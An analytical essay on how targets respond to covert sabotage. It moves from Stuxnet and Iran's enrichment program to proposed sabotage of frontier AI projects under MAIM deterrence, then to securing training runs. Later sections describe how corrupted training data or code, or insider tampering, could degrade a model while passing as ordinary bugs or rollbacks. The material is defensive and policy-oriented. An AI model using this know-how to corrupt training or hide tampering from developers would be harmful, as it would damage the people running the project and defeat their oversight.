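# How targets respond to covert sabotage: hardening, dispersal, concealment and acceleration, from nuclear programs to AI projects

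## Covert sabotage and the ways a target can respond

Covert sabotage is damage that a state secretly does to a program and does not acknowledge. Saboteurs use malware, explosives, insiders, or parts tampered with before delivery. Their best-known targets are nuclear programs. Allied agents sabotaged Nazi Germany's program, and the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's. The usual aim is to delay the program, and whether that works depends partly on how the target responds. Some targets do much more than repair the damage. Two days after the April 2021 attack on its enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, well above any level it had reached before.

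Since 2025 strategists have debated a new kind of target, the frontier AI project, which is a company's or state's effort to build the most capable AI models of its time. Some want governments to threaten these projects with sabotage. The history of sabotage against nuclear programs is the obvious place to look for evidence of what would follow.

### Sabotage and its neighbors

Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define sabotage as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction here means the breakdowns, delays and workplace quarrels that every organization already has, and that the saboteur adds to. The definition applies whether or not the attacker admits the act, and sabotage is covert when the attacker does not.

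They also distinguish clandestine operations from covert ones, though ordinary speech treats the two words as the same. The target of a clandestine operation notices nothing wrong, while the target of a covert one may see the damage but cannot establish who caused it. Sabotage typically begins as clandestine and ends as covert, because the intrusion has to stay hidden but the target usually notices the broken machines.

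An open attack needs no such concealment, because it can overwhelm a defender who knows exactly what is happening. The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia were open attacks. They are good evidence of how computing services fail and recover, but much weaker evidence of how a government behaves when it is unsure who attacked it. Espionage relies on secret entry, as sabotage does, but a spy wants to keep collecting information, and breaking things puts that access at risk. Sanctions do their damage openly and offer relief in return for compliance. The law does not draw these distinctions as clearly, and the Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars* notes that sabotage still has no comprehensive legal definition.

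Secrecy also limits how much harm a saboteur can do. Rovner and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an operation big enough to matter is likely to be discovered before it takes effect, while one small enough to stay hidden may achieve little. So the typical victim of covert sabotage still has a program afterwards, with staff, money and most of its equipment, and can choose how to respond.

### What a target can do

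The smallest response is *repair*, in which the target replaces the broken parts, finds another supplier if the old one sold it sabotaged goods, and carries on as before. A target that thinks the damage was an accident will probably stop there.

*Hardening* means making the program more difficult to damage, through digital security, vetting of staff, physical protection or spare capacity. All of this takes money and time. Vetting also erodes trust, and a security service that hunts for traitors among the engineers may itself harm the program. Defending against one method of sabotage also leaves others available. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, feared hacking and electronic spying, so it went back to pagers, an obsolete technology with few suppliers. Israel exploited that scarcity, as Rovner and colleagues recount. In September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded, and the group's walkie-talkies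 exploded a day later.

A target can also practice *dispersal*, splitting the program among several sites so that no single attack stops it. This requires duplicate equipment and makes coordination harder. Dispersal often goes together with *concealment*, which means hiding sites, activities or progress from outsiders, including inspectors, and is often called "going dark" in the field. But a government can do one without the other. It can announce a second plant and invite inspectors in, or it can hide what happens inside a building at a publicly known address.

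*Acceleration* means raising a program's pace, scale or ambition above what it would have been without the attack. It is the response that matters most to the attacker and the hardest to establish, because no one can observe how the program would have developed otherwise. A plant that doubles its output in the year after an explosion may have ordered the new machines beforehand. To accelerate, a target needs either new resources or *slack*, which is unused capacity or permission to go faster. Although an attack cannot give a program more engineers, it can lead a cabinet to approve work that the existing engineers have been requesting for years.

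The target can also respond to the attacker directly, by retaliating or by offering to limit the program in exchange for something it wants. Or it can slow down or stop, which is what the attacker would like best. Iran accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement, but Rovner and colleagues credit sanctions and diplomatic incentives, and say sabotage played a supporting role at most.

A government can choose several of these responses at once, but some conflict. Building a bunker uses money that could have bought machines, so heavy hardening may slow a program down.

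### How secrecy changes the choice

The target may not notice that anyone has attacked it, because machines fail anyway and a patient saboteur makes the failures look ordinary. Targets can also suspect sabotage that didn't happen or overestimate sabotage that did. During the American War of Independence, one deluded petty criminal set about sabotaging British naval shipyards, and officers convinced themselves that they faced a large and well-directed gang. After a train derailment in India killed 151 people in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track. A state can therefore harden itself against sabotage that never took place or was much smaller than it feared, which makes it harder to infer cause and effect from the order of events.

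A target that is sure it was sabotaged may still not know who did it. Attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an attack, takes time and may end in a guess. This hampers retaliation more than any other response, because the target has to know whom to retaliate against. The problem is smaller in practice than in theory, because attackers sometimes want the victim to know. In February 2025, for example, Benjamin Netanyahu gave Donald Trump a golden pager, a reference to the exploding pagers Israel had used against Hezbollah the previous September.

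Doubt about the culprit also lets the victim keep quiet. Once a government names an attacker, its public may demand a response that its leaders would rather not make. By staying quiet, leaders can rebuild their defenses and study the attacker's methods without alerting anyone. A government that wants to escalate can instead announce the attack and present its next step as a response.

No one has told the target of covert sabotage what would make it stop. A state under sanctions knows who imposed them and roughly what would lift them. An attacker who denies involvement can hardly promise to stop, so the target has no assurance that slowing its program would bring relief. Iran could still infer that whoever was breaking its centrifuges wanted it to have fewer of them, but not how many fewer would be enough. These incentives should make bargaining and restraint less attractive relative to responses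 that require no partner, namely repair, hardening, dispersal, concealment and acceleration, though the cases may or may not bear this out.

### Uranium enrichment and the inspectors

Understanding the nuclear cases requires some knowledge of uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Plants turn uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and pipes draw off the gas nearer the center, which is very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers link a hundred or more into a cascade, in which each stage passes its product to the next.

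Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into reaching the first few percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5 to 20 percent means removing about 105 more, from 20 to 60 percent only 23, and from 60 to 90 percent only four.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work. They assign each kilogram of uranium at enrichment *x* a value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the total value of the feed. If a plant discards its waste at 0.3 percent and returns the leftovers of later stages to the start, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 separative work units. The shares are as follows.

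| Enrichment level | Typical use | Share of the work toward 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5 percent | Power reactors | about 78 percent |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors; the threshold for "highly enriched" | about 92 percent |
| 60 percent | Very little civilian use | about 98 percent |
| 90 percent | Weapons | 100 percent |

A damaged plant can still enrich uranium to a higher level. If it has a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enriching that to 60 percent takes only a few percent of the total work, and a modest number of surviving centrifuges can do it. A higher enrichment level therefore shows ambition and shortens the remaining distance to a weapon, but it doesn't show that the plant has recovered its capacity.

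Most of what outsiders know about these levels comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to a weapon. Inspectors visit, take samples and check the accounts, while cameras and seals cover the time between visits. The agency cannot halt a program, and its board can do little more than report a state to the UN Security Council. Basic safeguards also track nuclear material, so inspectors see little of the workshops that build centrifuges. A sabotaged state that wants to show its anger or hide its repairs can cut back any access it had granted beyond the minimum. AI projects have no comparable inspectorate.

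### Why the question now arises for AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. Each side, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for dominance. They thought the AI powers were already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

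The measures range from covertly degrading training runs to overt cyberattacks and, finally, physical attacks on data centers, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as MAIM's last resort. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers. An intruder or insider who corrupts the data or code can make the resulting model worse in ways that engineers may attribute to a bug.

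Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended MAIM against its critics. They argued that frontier projects are exposed because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They also pointed out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and they compared it to American efforts to forestall Iran's nuclear program. Because they drew this comparison themselves, Iran's reaction is a fair test of MAIM.

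Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM does not need attribution, since the risk of losing a project deters a state whoever the saboteur might be. This seems right about the decision to start a project, but it is less convincing about the decision after an attack, when a target that wants to reassure the saboteur has to know who it is. Hendrycks and Khoja do want states to signal in advance what they would sabotage, with fully autonomous AI research as the leading candidate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise hold that deterrence requires red lines that the parties can monitor and have communicated. With such signals, a target would know what the saboteur wants it to stop, but the saboteur would lose some of the deniability that makes sabotage attractive.

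A demand might still fail. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that halting one's own project is about as bad as having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives a state little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still steer a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend on protection what it would have spent on research. They count hardening as a burden on the target and, if the target also refuses to talk, as evidence of hostile intent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard resilience as something the United States should seek for the sake of stability. These positions are hard to reconcile, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to covert means, only the threat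 of missiles would remain.

Policy reports now discuss sabotage of AI projects. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges American officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they might intervene against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks). According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Even if he is right, retaliation is only one of the responses listed above. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers the United States as a possible victim and calls the lack of a clear posture for deterring theft and sabotage a significant gap.

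Whether sabotage is wise depends partly on how much the target speeds up in response, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a program has *T* months of work left, sabotage delays it by *d* months, and it then works faster by a fraction *g* until it finishes. The attacker gains time only if *d* is greater than *Tg*/(1 + *g*). With three years of work left, a six-month setback gains the attacker nothing if the program then runs 20 percent faster. If the pace rises by only 5 percent, the attacker keeps more than four of the six months. This calculation leaves out visibility, which may matter as much, because an attacker who can no longer see the program cannot tell whether the delay was real or where to aim next.

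## How Iran found and repaired the Stuxnet damage

To judge whether sabotage was worthwhile, an attacker has to know how much delay it caused. Stuxnet is the best-documented case, yet analysts working from the same inspection records still disagree about the delay. The case also shows one target before and after it understood what was happening. For up to two and a half years, Iran's centrifuges were breaking and it didn't know the cause. From the summer of 2010 it had the code responsible, which foreign security firms were analyzing and explaining in public.

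### Breakage that looked ordinary

At Natanz, Iran relied on the IR-1, a fragile centrifuge of Pakistani design. Stuxnet took over the computers that controlled the centrifuges through frequency converters, which set the speed of the motors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe one version that drove the machines far above their normal speed for 15 minutes, waited about four weeks, slowed them down for 50 minutes, and then waited again. It also disabled the warnings meant to alert operators. Fifteen minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach the speed at which they were certain to break apart, which would fit an attack meant to cause a series of failures rather than a single large crash.

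The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the malware must have arrived on a removable drive or something similar. Albright and colleagues suggest that staff carried it in unknowingly. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that a Dutch newspaper has since claimed that a Dutch engineer working at the plant delivered it.

An earlier version of Stuxnet was stealthier. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates it to late 2007 and explains that it secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, the plant's unit of construction. This could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The German security expert Ralph Langner, who analyzed both versions, considers the later attack on rotor speeds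 much simpler, and argues in *To kill a centrifuge* that its makers were by then less careful to keep it secret. The two versions illustrate the trade-off between effect and concealment that Rovner and colleagues describe.

Iran had good reason to blame the centrifuges themselves, because up to 10 percent of IR-1s broke each year even without sabotage. In 2008 an official from a government that followed the program closely told the institute's staff that Iran was already running them below their intended speed so that fewer would break. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) puts the failure rate under attack at perhaps more than 20 percent, twice the normal rate, but operators used to replacing hundreds of machines a year could still suspect bad parts or assembly.

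The trouble was worst in A26, the second module Iran built. IAEA inspectors recorded the state of each cascade every few months, and Albright and colleagues collected the figures. Each cascade held 164 machines. The last column is the total number of machines enriching uranium across the whole main plant.

| Date | A26 cascades enriching | A26 cascades under vacuum (usually spinning, but without uranium) | A26 cascades out of use | Machines enriching, whole plant |
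|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4,592 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3,936 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3,772 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3,936 |
| August 28, 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 |

Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 machines. IAEA cameras at the plant's doors filmed workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment, as the Washington Post's Joby Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (2011). The inspectors examined the machines but could not tell why they had failed. The inspectors had no formal right to ask, according to Kim Zetter (2011). Iranian officials told them the machines had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. This may have been partly true, since 12 of A26's cascades contained no uranium in November.

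Stuxnet also harmed the people in Iran's program. Vićić and colleagues describe recriminations, temporary shutdowns of large blocks of centrifuges, and the firing of nuclear scientists, while officials began to doubt that their engineers could make the program work. One participant in the operation said the failures were meant to "make them feel they were stupid", and that they had that effect. These details come from David Sanger of the New York Times, whose sources were officials in the United States, Europe and Israel. People who ran an operation have an interest in presenting it as a psychological success, and the number of people Iran dismissed remains unknown. Still, the harm is plausible, and replacing centrifuges would not undo it. A program that fires competent engineers for faults they did not cause loses their skill, and those who remain learn not to report problems.

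### Discovery from outside

VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet after a coding error caused the malware to spread beyond its target. One of the company's researchers, Sergey Ulasen, announced the find on a security forum on July 12, 2010. Iran had not identified the malware, at least not publicly. According to Vićić and colleagues, the attackers had written the code to stop and delete itself in 2012.

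Other firms then worked out what the malware was for. Its code treated 1,064 cycles per second as a motor's normal speed, within one cycle of the figure that an official close to the IAEA gave for the IR-1. This is strong evidence about the intended target, but not about what happened there. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter the malware looked for. Iran had bought converters from several countries and changed suppliers more than once, so its smuggling habits may have accidentally protected cascades fitted with other types.

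The Iranian government took about four months to acknowledge the attack, and its officials contradicted one another. On November 23, 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago" and that vigilant staff had prevented any harm. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had created problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Salehi's account looks like an attempt to save face. It would mean that Iran knew of the malware well before Ulasen did, and it is hard to see why a government that had found the malware would then let 11 cascades fail.

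Iran had replaced most of the broken machines before the news from Belarus. The removals that Warrick described ran from late 2009 to the spring of 2010, and new machines arrived almost as fast as the old ones left, despite sanctions on the parts. These quick repairs were partly for show. One European diplomat told Warrick that the Iranians were determined to keep any drop in production out of the IAEA's reports. After July 2010, Iran tried to get rid of the malware. In mid-November it briefly halted all enrichment at the plant without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have been cleaning its computers or dealing with fresh damage, and the inspection record fits both explanations.

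### The dispute over the effect

Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1s, more than a tenth of those installed. Diplomats cited by Warrick said 900 to 1,000, and Zetter reported later estimates of between 1,000 and 2,000. These counts don't show why the machines were replaced. By Zetter's figures, the plant would normally have replaced about 800 machines a year, or 400 in six months. If the 1,000 includes ordinary breakage, the excess was nearer 600. Iran may also have removed undamaged machines as a precaution.

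The dates also conflict. Sanger's sources described an attack that disabled nearly 1,000 machines a few weeks after the malware had become public. According to the IAEA's counts, the mass disconnection happened before the end of January 2010, and there was no comparable drop between May and late August. The inspectors' records are the better evidence on timing.

The number of machines *installed*, by contrast, rose to a peak of 8,692 in November 2009, while the sabotage was under way, and began to rise again after August 2010. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, emphasized this growth. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she argued that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and inconclusive, that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it might in hindsight have benefited Iran on balance. Ynetnews reported that she told the British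 press the worm had not hindered Iran's ability to install more machines and that Iran's enrichment capacity had increased.

Installed machines, however, are a poor measure of capacity. Nearly a third of the 8,692 were in the third module, which had not yet enriched anything. August 2010 was also a low point, with 18 percent fewer machines working than a year before, so some of the later growth was only recovery. By November 2010 about 4,800 machines were enriching, roughly 1,000 more than in August but hardly more than the 4,592 of August 2009. Iran may have had other reasons for leaving cascades idle, but such slow growth is hard to reconcile with the view that Stuxnet did no harm.

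Production figures give Barzashka better support. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium, the material for power reactors, increased between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were failing, and stayed at the higher level for months. According to the Cato Institute, the stock rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. These longer-term figures don't establish whether Stuxnet set Iran back, because most of them come from the years after the repair, and the stock could have grown tenfold even if Iran lost a year near the start.

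Even monthly output can hide damage, because a plant short of working centrifuges can keep up production by feeding in more uranium and extracting less uranium-235 from each kilogram. If a plant making uranium enriched to 3.5 percent lets the share of uranium-235 in its waste rise from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, each kilogram of product takes about 16 percent less enrichment effort (by the formula for separative work) but about 28 percent more feed. Albright and colleagues found that Iran used more feed for each kilogram of product between February and August 2010 than in the three months before, though they could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason. The plant was still inefficient after the attack. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reported that output had reached about 150 kilograms a month but took 5,860 machines, disproportionately more than the year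 before. Sabotage could explain this, but so could aging machines or poor materials.

In February 2011 Albright, Brannan and Walrond called Stuxnet's effect "significant", according to the newspaper Dawn, because the attack rattled the Iranians, delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce centrifuges. They conceded that it did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium. Their argument about scarcity now looks weak. The Iran Times reported that they thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges, of which it had already used about 11,000. By late 2013 Iran had installed around 18,000, so either the shortage was less severe than they believed or Iran could get around it.

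In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the American political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same inspection reports and the institute's analyses of them, but focused less on whether Iran gained than on how little such a sophisticated weapon had achieved. He concluded that it temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment at best. He took this as evidence against the popular idea that computer attacks favor the weak and make defense hopeless, since the operation needed the resources of powerful states and still achieved only modest results. He returned to the point in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), his exchange with Lucas Kello, arguing that fear of discovery had made the planners settle for degrading the plant's efficiency.

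Lindsay and Barzashka disagree less than they first appear to. Both doubt that Stuxnet did lasting harm, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports Barzashka's concession that growth might have been faster without it. But Barzashka also claims that the attack benefited Iran on balance. That would require Iran to have gained something from the attack that it would not otherwise have had, so evidence that the damage was small is not enough to support it.

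One candidate is the higher enrichment level, and the other is better security. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, a step that Barzashka cited in comments to HuffPost UK. But that was five months before the discovery of the malware, and Iran's stated reason was fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Unless Iran secretly knew about the malware by then, the step cannot have been a response to it.

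### What discovery changed

A target cannot deliberately respond to sabotage it does not know about. Before July 2010, Iran reacted to the symptoms by replacing machines, shutting down cascades and punishing staff. These measures hurt its own program without obstructing the attackers, who could send in new versions by much the same route. Once the code became public, so did the method, and Iran could search its own computers for the code.

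Vićić and colleagues have a formal model of why this shift matters. It leaves physical damage out and considers only what an attack does to the target's confidence. The target's project has a true chance of success *b*, but the target sees only a signal of it, which an attack shrinks from *b* to *b*/(1 + *γ*). Success is worth *V*, and persisting costs *S* in sanctions. Without any possibility of sabotage, the target would give up if *b* were below *S*/*V*. Now let *p* be the probability, in the target's eyes, that its enemy is incapable of such attacks. If the enemy does attack, the target gives up whenever *b* is below

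*S* / [*V*(*p*/(1 + *γ*) + 1 − *p*)].

Suppose *S*/*V* = 0.3 and an attack halves the signal, so that *γ* = 1. An unsuspecting target, with *p* = 0.8, abandons any project whose true chance of success is below 50 percent. A suspicious target, with *p* = 0.1, abandons only those below about 32 percent, so the attack achieves almost nothing. If nobody is attacking the suspicious target, it will persist with projects whose true chance of success is as low as 16 percent, because it blames its own failures on sabotage. The attacker may then have to keep attacking just to stop the target from becoming bolder.

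This model is only partly convincing as an account of Stuxnet. Iran kept installing centrifuges the whole time it was blaming its own engineers, so the loss of confidence never came close to stopping the program. The serious negotiations of 2013 to 2015 came after the sabotage was discovered, when the effect should largely have worn off according to the model. The half of the model that deals with suspicion is more useful, because it gives a reason why a state that has once found sabotage might press on through later setbacks, including those that sabotage didn't cause.

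The discovery of Stuxnet almost certainly left Iran better defended in one respect. Lindsay pointed out that Iran had been relying on default passwords and had not patched publicly known weaknesses that Stuxnet exploited. After the discovery, it received free patches and expert analysis from security researchers around the world. Barzashka went further, Datamation reported, arguing that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This seems right, but the benefit depended on the worm being discovered. If the code had stayed hidden until it deleted itself on schedule in 2012, Iran would have had the broken machines without learning anything from the attack.

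There is much less evidence that Iran became hard to penetrate. In early 2011 IAEA inspectors could not tell whether Iran had cleared the malware from its equipment, and Warrick reported an estimate that at least 60,000 Iranian computers had been infected. In April 2012 another piece of malware wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry, and a month later researchers announced that they had found Flame, a large spying program related to Stuxnet that had been running undetected in Iran.

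Later saboteurs at Natanz used explosives, perhaps because better digital security left them little choice, or perhaps because they wanted more destruction than malware had caused. Since both explanations are plausible, the change of method does not show that Iran's digital defenses worked.

According to the Iran Times summary of the February 2011 analysis, Iran would probably fear disloyal insiders and distrust the smuggled goods on which its program depended. A buyer who suspects every foreign component has to test it, replace it or learn to make it at home, which slows the work even when the component is sound.

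Iran also invested in forces that could attack others. It set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. In January 2013 General William Shelton, then head of US Air Force Space Command, said that the attack on Natanz had led Iran to build up its capabilities. By then malware called Shamoon had wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran for the attack. Hackers were also flooding American banks' websites with traffic by then, and the United States later charged them with working for the Iranian state.

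It is uncertain how much of this Stuxnet caused. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had hijacked Twitter's front page in December 2009, seven months before Stuxnet was discovered, and that year's mass protests had already given the government a strong motive to spend money on controlling the internet. Shamoon, which erased data, was more like the attack on Iran's oil ministry four months earlier than like Stuxnet. Stuxnet most likely enlarged and hastened a buildup that had already begun. Little of that buildup protected centrifuges, since hackers who can take a bank offline do nothing to keep malware out of an enrichment plant. It did give Iran a cheap way to retaliate, a drawback that saboteurs will miss if they count only the months of delay at Natanz.

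## Securing an AI project after a first attack

Iran blamed its own engineers for Stuxnet's damage because its centrifuges already broke often. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. A large training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, and at that scale some part fails every few hours or even every few minutes. A developer must distinguish sabotage from these ordinary failures before it can respond.

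### Telling tampering from bad luck

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and combine their results. Usually every chip must finish before any can go on, so one broken part stops the whole run. Large clusters have so many parts that failures are frequent even when each part is very reliable. If each network link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs lasts five years on average, the first will fail after about 26 minutes, which agrees with the estimate of under half an hour in *MCCL* (2026).

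Developers have published failure figures for several real training runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports recent figures from Meta. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects older figures from Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Google published its own in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Developer | Scale | Failures |
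|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 3, 2024) | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours |
| Meta (reported in 2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | 678 unexpected interruptions, or 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers |
| Meta (estimate for a larger cluster) | 100,000 GPUs | one failure every 18 minutes |
| ByteDance | three months | 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which gave no clear error message |
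| Google (Gemini 2.5) | several groups of 8,960 chips | hardware interruptions several times an hour |

In most of these cases a server crashes or a connection drops, and software restarts the job. Silent data corruption is more troublesome because a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the mistake can spread through the model. The first symptom may be a sudden rise in training error, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that many such instabilities come from the model's design, the training settings or the data. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

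Finding the faulty machine takes time. Meta traced 37 interruptions in its later run to bad numerical results from seven servers, and the investigations lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, the fault affected 32 of the model's two trillion numbers. Meta's engineers now also run identical training on individual servers, with random variation switched off, and look for results that differ. Google immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares the intermediate results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps in training Gemini 2.5, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

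Repeating calculations would miss much of what a saboteur might do. It can reveal a faulty chip, but if someone has altered the software or the data, both attempts give the same wrong answer. Errors from a bad chip stop once engineers remove the server, so errors that continue on healthy servers point to the code, the data or the model's design, where tampering looks much like an honest mistake. Meta's engineers left only seven of their 678 interruptions unexplained, but they attributed another 48 to software bugs, and that classification doesn't show how the bugs got there.

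In one publicly known case of alleged tampering by an insider, ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for what it called malicious interference with model training. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (TechNode, 2024) reports that the company sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with a project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million. According to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024), some alleged that the intern sat in meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance called the rumored scale seriously exaggerated and said that its large models were unharmed. But even by the company's account, a junior employee with no state backing kept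 tampering into a second month, and a trained agent would presumably be harder to catch.

### What checkpoints save

Developers limit the damage from all these failures by saving *checkpoints*, copies of the model's numbers and the state of training from which the run can resume. Suppose a 90-day run saves one every hour. If a saboteur or a worn-out part crashes the run 40 minutes after the last checkpoint and restarting takes ten minutes, the developer loses 50 minutes, or about 0.04 percent of the run.

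Now suppose the saboteur quietly corrupts the training from day 30, and engineers notice on day 44 and take three days to find the cause. They must return to the checkpoint from day 30, so they lose 17 days, almost a fifth of the run. If they had kept only the last week's checkpoints, every saved copy would be corrupted, and they would have to either try to repair the model or start again and lose all 47 days. The loss depends mostly on how long the corruption goes unnoticed. A developer that has caught one saboteur would therefore do well to keep old checkpoints for months, on storage that the training system cannot overwrite, and to test them regularly for signs that the model has got worse.

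Crude attacks achieve little partly because developers already expect constant breakdowns. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta calculate that on 100,000 GPUs, a failure every 18 minutes with a ten-minute recovery would leave only 44 percent of the time for useful work. They divided the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the useful share to 80 percent. Meta did this to avoid wasting expensive chips, but the same design would limit the damage from an attack that knocked out individual servers.

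Because developers routinely roll back training runs, sabotage that forces a rollback is also less conspicuous. About 4.5 percent of the steps that Google computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or rollbacks made while debugging the model, so one more rollback would be unlikely to raise suspicion of a foreign intelligence service. Checkpoints also protect only the training run, while much of a developer's work consists of smaller experiments that researchers use to decide what to train next. A corrupted experiment may persuade them to drop a good idea, and they would have no reason to revisit that decision if it still looked right.

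### Security levels for theft and for sabotage

The usual standard for AI security comes from RAND, an American research organization. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five levels of protection for a model's weights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without having to train it.

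| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders | up to $1 million | months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | up to $10 million | about a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | several years |

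Two documents extend this scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies it to the methods and know-how that make models better, which are harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), written on behalf of a task force of engineers and security specialists, sets out draft requirements for level 5. These aim to protect secrecy and also to stop anyone from corrupting the model or putting it out of use, goals that security engineers call integrity and availability.

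Under the draft, developers would build and train their models on a network with no outside connection. They would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves within that network, which would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. Staff would go through vetting in five tiers, and at least two authorized people would have to be present in protected areas. Buyers would inspect hardware for counterfeits and tampering and use more than one supplier where they could. Outside data would wait in a separate staging area while software checked it for content meant to corrupt a model, and people would review what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot yet stop a sophisticated attacker.

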